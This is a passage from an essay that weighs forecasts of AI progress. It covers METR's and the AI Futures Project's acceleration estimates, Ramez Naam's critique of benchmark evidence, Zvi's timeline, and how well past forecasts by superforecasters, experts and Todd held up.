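A bigger weakness is that the methods are not independent. Nearly all use Anthropic's data or METR's reading of them, so they would probably all be wrong together. METR said it would not be surprised if total progress had sped up by only 1.3 times, and a forecast that starts from 1.7 for AI alone leaves little room for that. The last row has a further problem, because in August even the most aggressive version of the group's model put the chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November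 at less than 4 per cent. When a model fails that badly, keeping only the simulations that reached 1.7 makes sense if the model is sound and events were unusual, but if the model is wrong, those simulations are no more trustworthy than the rest. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of the failure but reached no firm conclusion. They also say that they published quickly and may have made errors, though they doubt that any would change the main result.

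In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam objects to the evidence itself, arguing that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark, whereas real work is messy. He says internal data from OpenAI and Google show that AI can handle only much shorter tasks in practice than METR's chart or *AI 2027* suggests. He adds that, at an 80 per cent success rate, OpenAI's real-world time horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than either predicted.

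Other evidence partly supports Naam. When Epoch AI tried six models on real tasks from its own work in November 2026, none met the standard it expects of employees, not even the two that lead its capabilities index. But Naam uses hardly any data from Anthropic, where the acceleration in METR's report took place, and four months is a short period for judging a trend. METR's interviews at Anthropic also suggest that AI can speed up research a good deal while falling short of an employee. Naam's evidence counts most against the step that the AI Futures Project expects within about a year, from today's assistants to a system that needs no human researchers.

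Zvi's forecast in *Quickly, There's No Time* falls between them. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent and would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He suspects some people are overreacting to a report that mostly confirmed what the laboratories had already said. He also notes that small changes in the growth rate of an exponential trend can greatly shift a forecast date.

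### How good have the forecasts been?

Recent forecasts of AI capabilities were mostly too low. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of progress with the predictions of several groups. Superforecasters and the public were the furthest off. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd also underestimated progress. In August 2025 he predicted a score of 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and 97 per cent in 2030. The best model had reached 94 per cent by September 2026.

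*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. It asked how long the best 80 per cent time horizon would be by the end of the year. The figure stood at 1.5 hours when the survey began, and the median forecasts were 3.4 hours from experts and 3.5 from superforecasters. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Claude Mythos, which nearly matched both year-end forecasts.

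Researchers' forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, the median respondent did not expect AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, until about 2054. OpenAI announced a solution to one in September 2026. Mathematicians are still checking it, which could take years, but Todd reports that AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October.

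This record is better than the number of misses suggests, because many of them share one cause. Capabilities began to improve faster in 2024, and anyone who missed that change would have forecast too little progress on mathematics, coding and time horizons. Todd says that he often placed his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new, and that he did better once he stopped. Some forecasts were too high instead. The AI Futures Project estimates that events have moved 70 to 90 per cent as fast as in its scenario *AI 2027*, although company revenue is ahead of the scenario.

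Forecasters have done better on the economy. Most expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd agrees that there hasn't been one. This supports the superforecasters' 3.75 per cent, since their question was about economic growth, but only weakly, because hardly anyone had predicted such an effect this early.

The same caution applies to FRI's panel. Its median expert gives an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050. The definition is strict, since the AI must beat nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation and cost no more than five times as much as a person. An expert whose forecast for December had nearly come true by May should probably bring the 2050 date forward too, though the record doesn't show by how much.

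Researchers' expectations about compute deserve less weight than their reports about it. Someone who spent last year waiting for GPUs knows about the wait first-hand, but how much companies will spend on GPUs in five years depends on investors, customers and rivals. When experts in FRI's tournament forecast this spending, their highest estimate was growth of 20 per cent a year, and actual growth was about 250 per cent.
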